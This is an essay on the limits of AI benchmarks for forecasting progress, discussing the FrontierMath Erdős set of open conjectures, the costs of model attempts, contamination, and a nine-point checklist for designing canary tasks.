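On the first benchmark, a forecaster would see almost no progress for two years, then a leap, then a plateau. On the second, she could extend a straight line through the first three years of scores and correctly predict the next four. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that we can learn little about the pace of progress from the slopes and bends in charts of benchmark scores unless the scores have natural units, which most don't.

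The second benchmark needs easy tasks to measure today's weaker models and, for future models, tasks far beyond today's best. METR ran short of long tasks for this reason. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in early 2026, months before Fable 5 reached 88%. Some of that difference may come from the corrections, but a test that goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within months is useful only briefly.

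When a test's tasks range widely in difficulty, few of them are near any one model's level, so designers need more tasks to separate two similar models. They also need people to check that the hardest tasks are possible, because no model can yet solve them.

### Problems with no known answer

An unsolved mathematical problem has no known answer to leak. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. The benchmark FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose as the most interesting and difficult.

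In the Erdős set, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Because a model can succeed by showing that a conjecture is false, the set avoids a weakness of Epoch AI's earlier set of open problems. In that set, the model had to find an object that a program could check, and Epoch AI estimated that 10% to 40% of the problems were impossible because no such object existed.

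Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra nearly had a third success, on a problem from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Adamczewski and Bloom explain that they measured its spending at an older model's rates because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time. At the real prices, the disproof cost $405, so they didn't count it.

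Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The table includes the attempts from the official run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problem 74 in every attempt but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, so a forecaster with only one canary could have seen constant success or none at all, depending on which problem she chose. Successes on different problems are also less independent than they seem. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, collections of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and a single new idea might solve all seven.

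A failure doesn't show that a model can't do the mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. AI companies have disclosed little about how many attempts such results take, so we can't compare these results with Astra's 3%.

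The published solutions can now enter the training data of future models. Epoch AI's remedy is to remove the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. This prevents contamination, but it brings back the selection effect from Humanity's Last Exam, because earlier models failed the remaining problems.

### What benchmarks can still do

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes critics' complaints that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

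Yet he also thinks benchmarks made machine learning what it is. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, but researchers put theirs online and competed for higher scores. He writes in the book that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". In 2012, for instance, a neural network beat other methods by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, and researchers turned to neural networks, the approach behind today's AI.

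Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* offers a way to reconcile the two views. Defenders use a benchmark as a compass, to find out which model or method is better, while critics object to using it as a certificate that a model has reached some level of ability. FrontierMath provides some evidence for this distinction, because correcting errors in its problems raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Rankings can still be wrong if a fault helps some models more than others, for instance if only one company has trained on the answers.

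Forecasters usually want a canary task to show whether AI has reached a certain level. This is the less reliable use, because a single pass or failure leaves no other results to average out a flaw in the task.

Even a realistic benchmark may be a poor guide to AI's effects on the economy. OpenAI's GDPval consists of job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to write, and GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it soon after the benchmark was released. But the Epoch AI staff member who tested agents on his own work points out that AI's economic effects remained small, and he concludes that benchmarks like this are a flawed way to predict automation.

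Slow economic effects alone don't prove him right, since companies take time to adopt new tools. His own trials are more direct evidence, because the agents failed even when someone was trying to use them. AA-Briefcase also suggests that models struggle when they have to find what they need among thousands of files. A forecaster predicting job losses should therefore also watch what work employers hand over to AI.

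### A checklist for a canary task

1. Have several qualified people do the task first, and check that the test accepts their work. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems they reviewed.
2. Test only what the instructions ask for. No model should fail because it didn't guess the name "get_annotation".
3. Choose the task for what success would show, and have current models try it several times. One failure was enough to select many of the questions in the example based on Humanity's Last Exam.
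4. Fix the harness, the number of attempts and the budget, including how to calculate costs. Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 problem didn't count because it cost $105 too much.
5. Block access to the answer, or choose a problem that nobody has solved. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro when it couldn't look up repairs.
6. Write variants in advance and keep them private until a model passes the original. Castillo could check for training on the pelican prompt because he had 47 other combinations to compare it with.
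7. Record partial progress as well as passes. On AA-Briefcase, the share of criteria met can show improvement while models still complete very few tasks.
8. Add easier and harder tasks of the same kind. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was too hard for most models and, within months, too easy for the best.
9. Write down what should change outside the test if a pass means what you think it does. GDPval's results would have been easier to interpret if forecasters had said beforehand which jobs should change, and by when.
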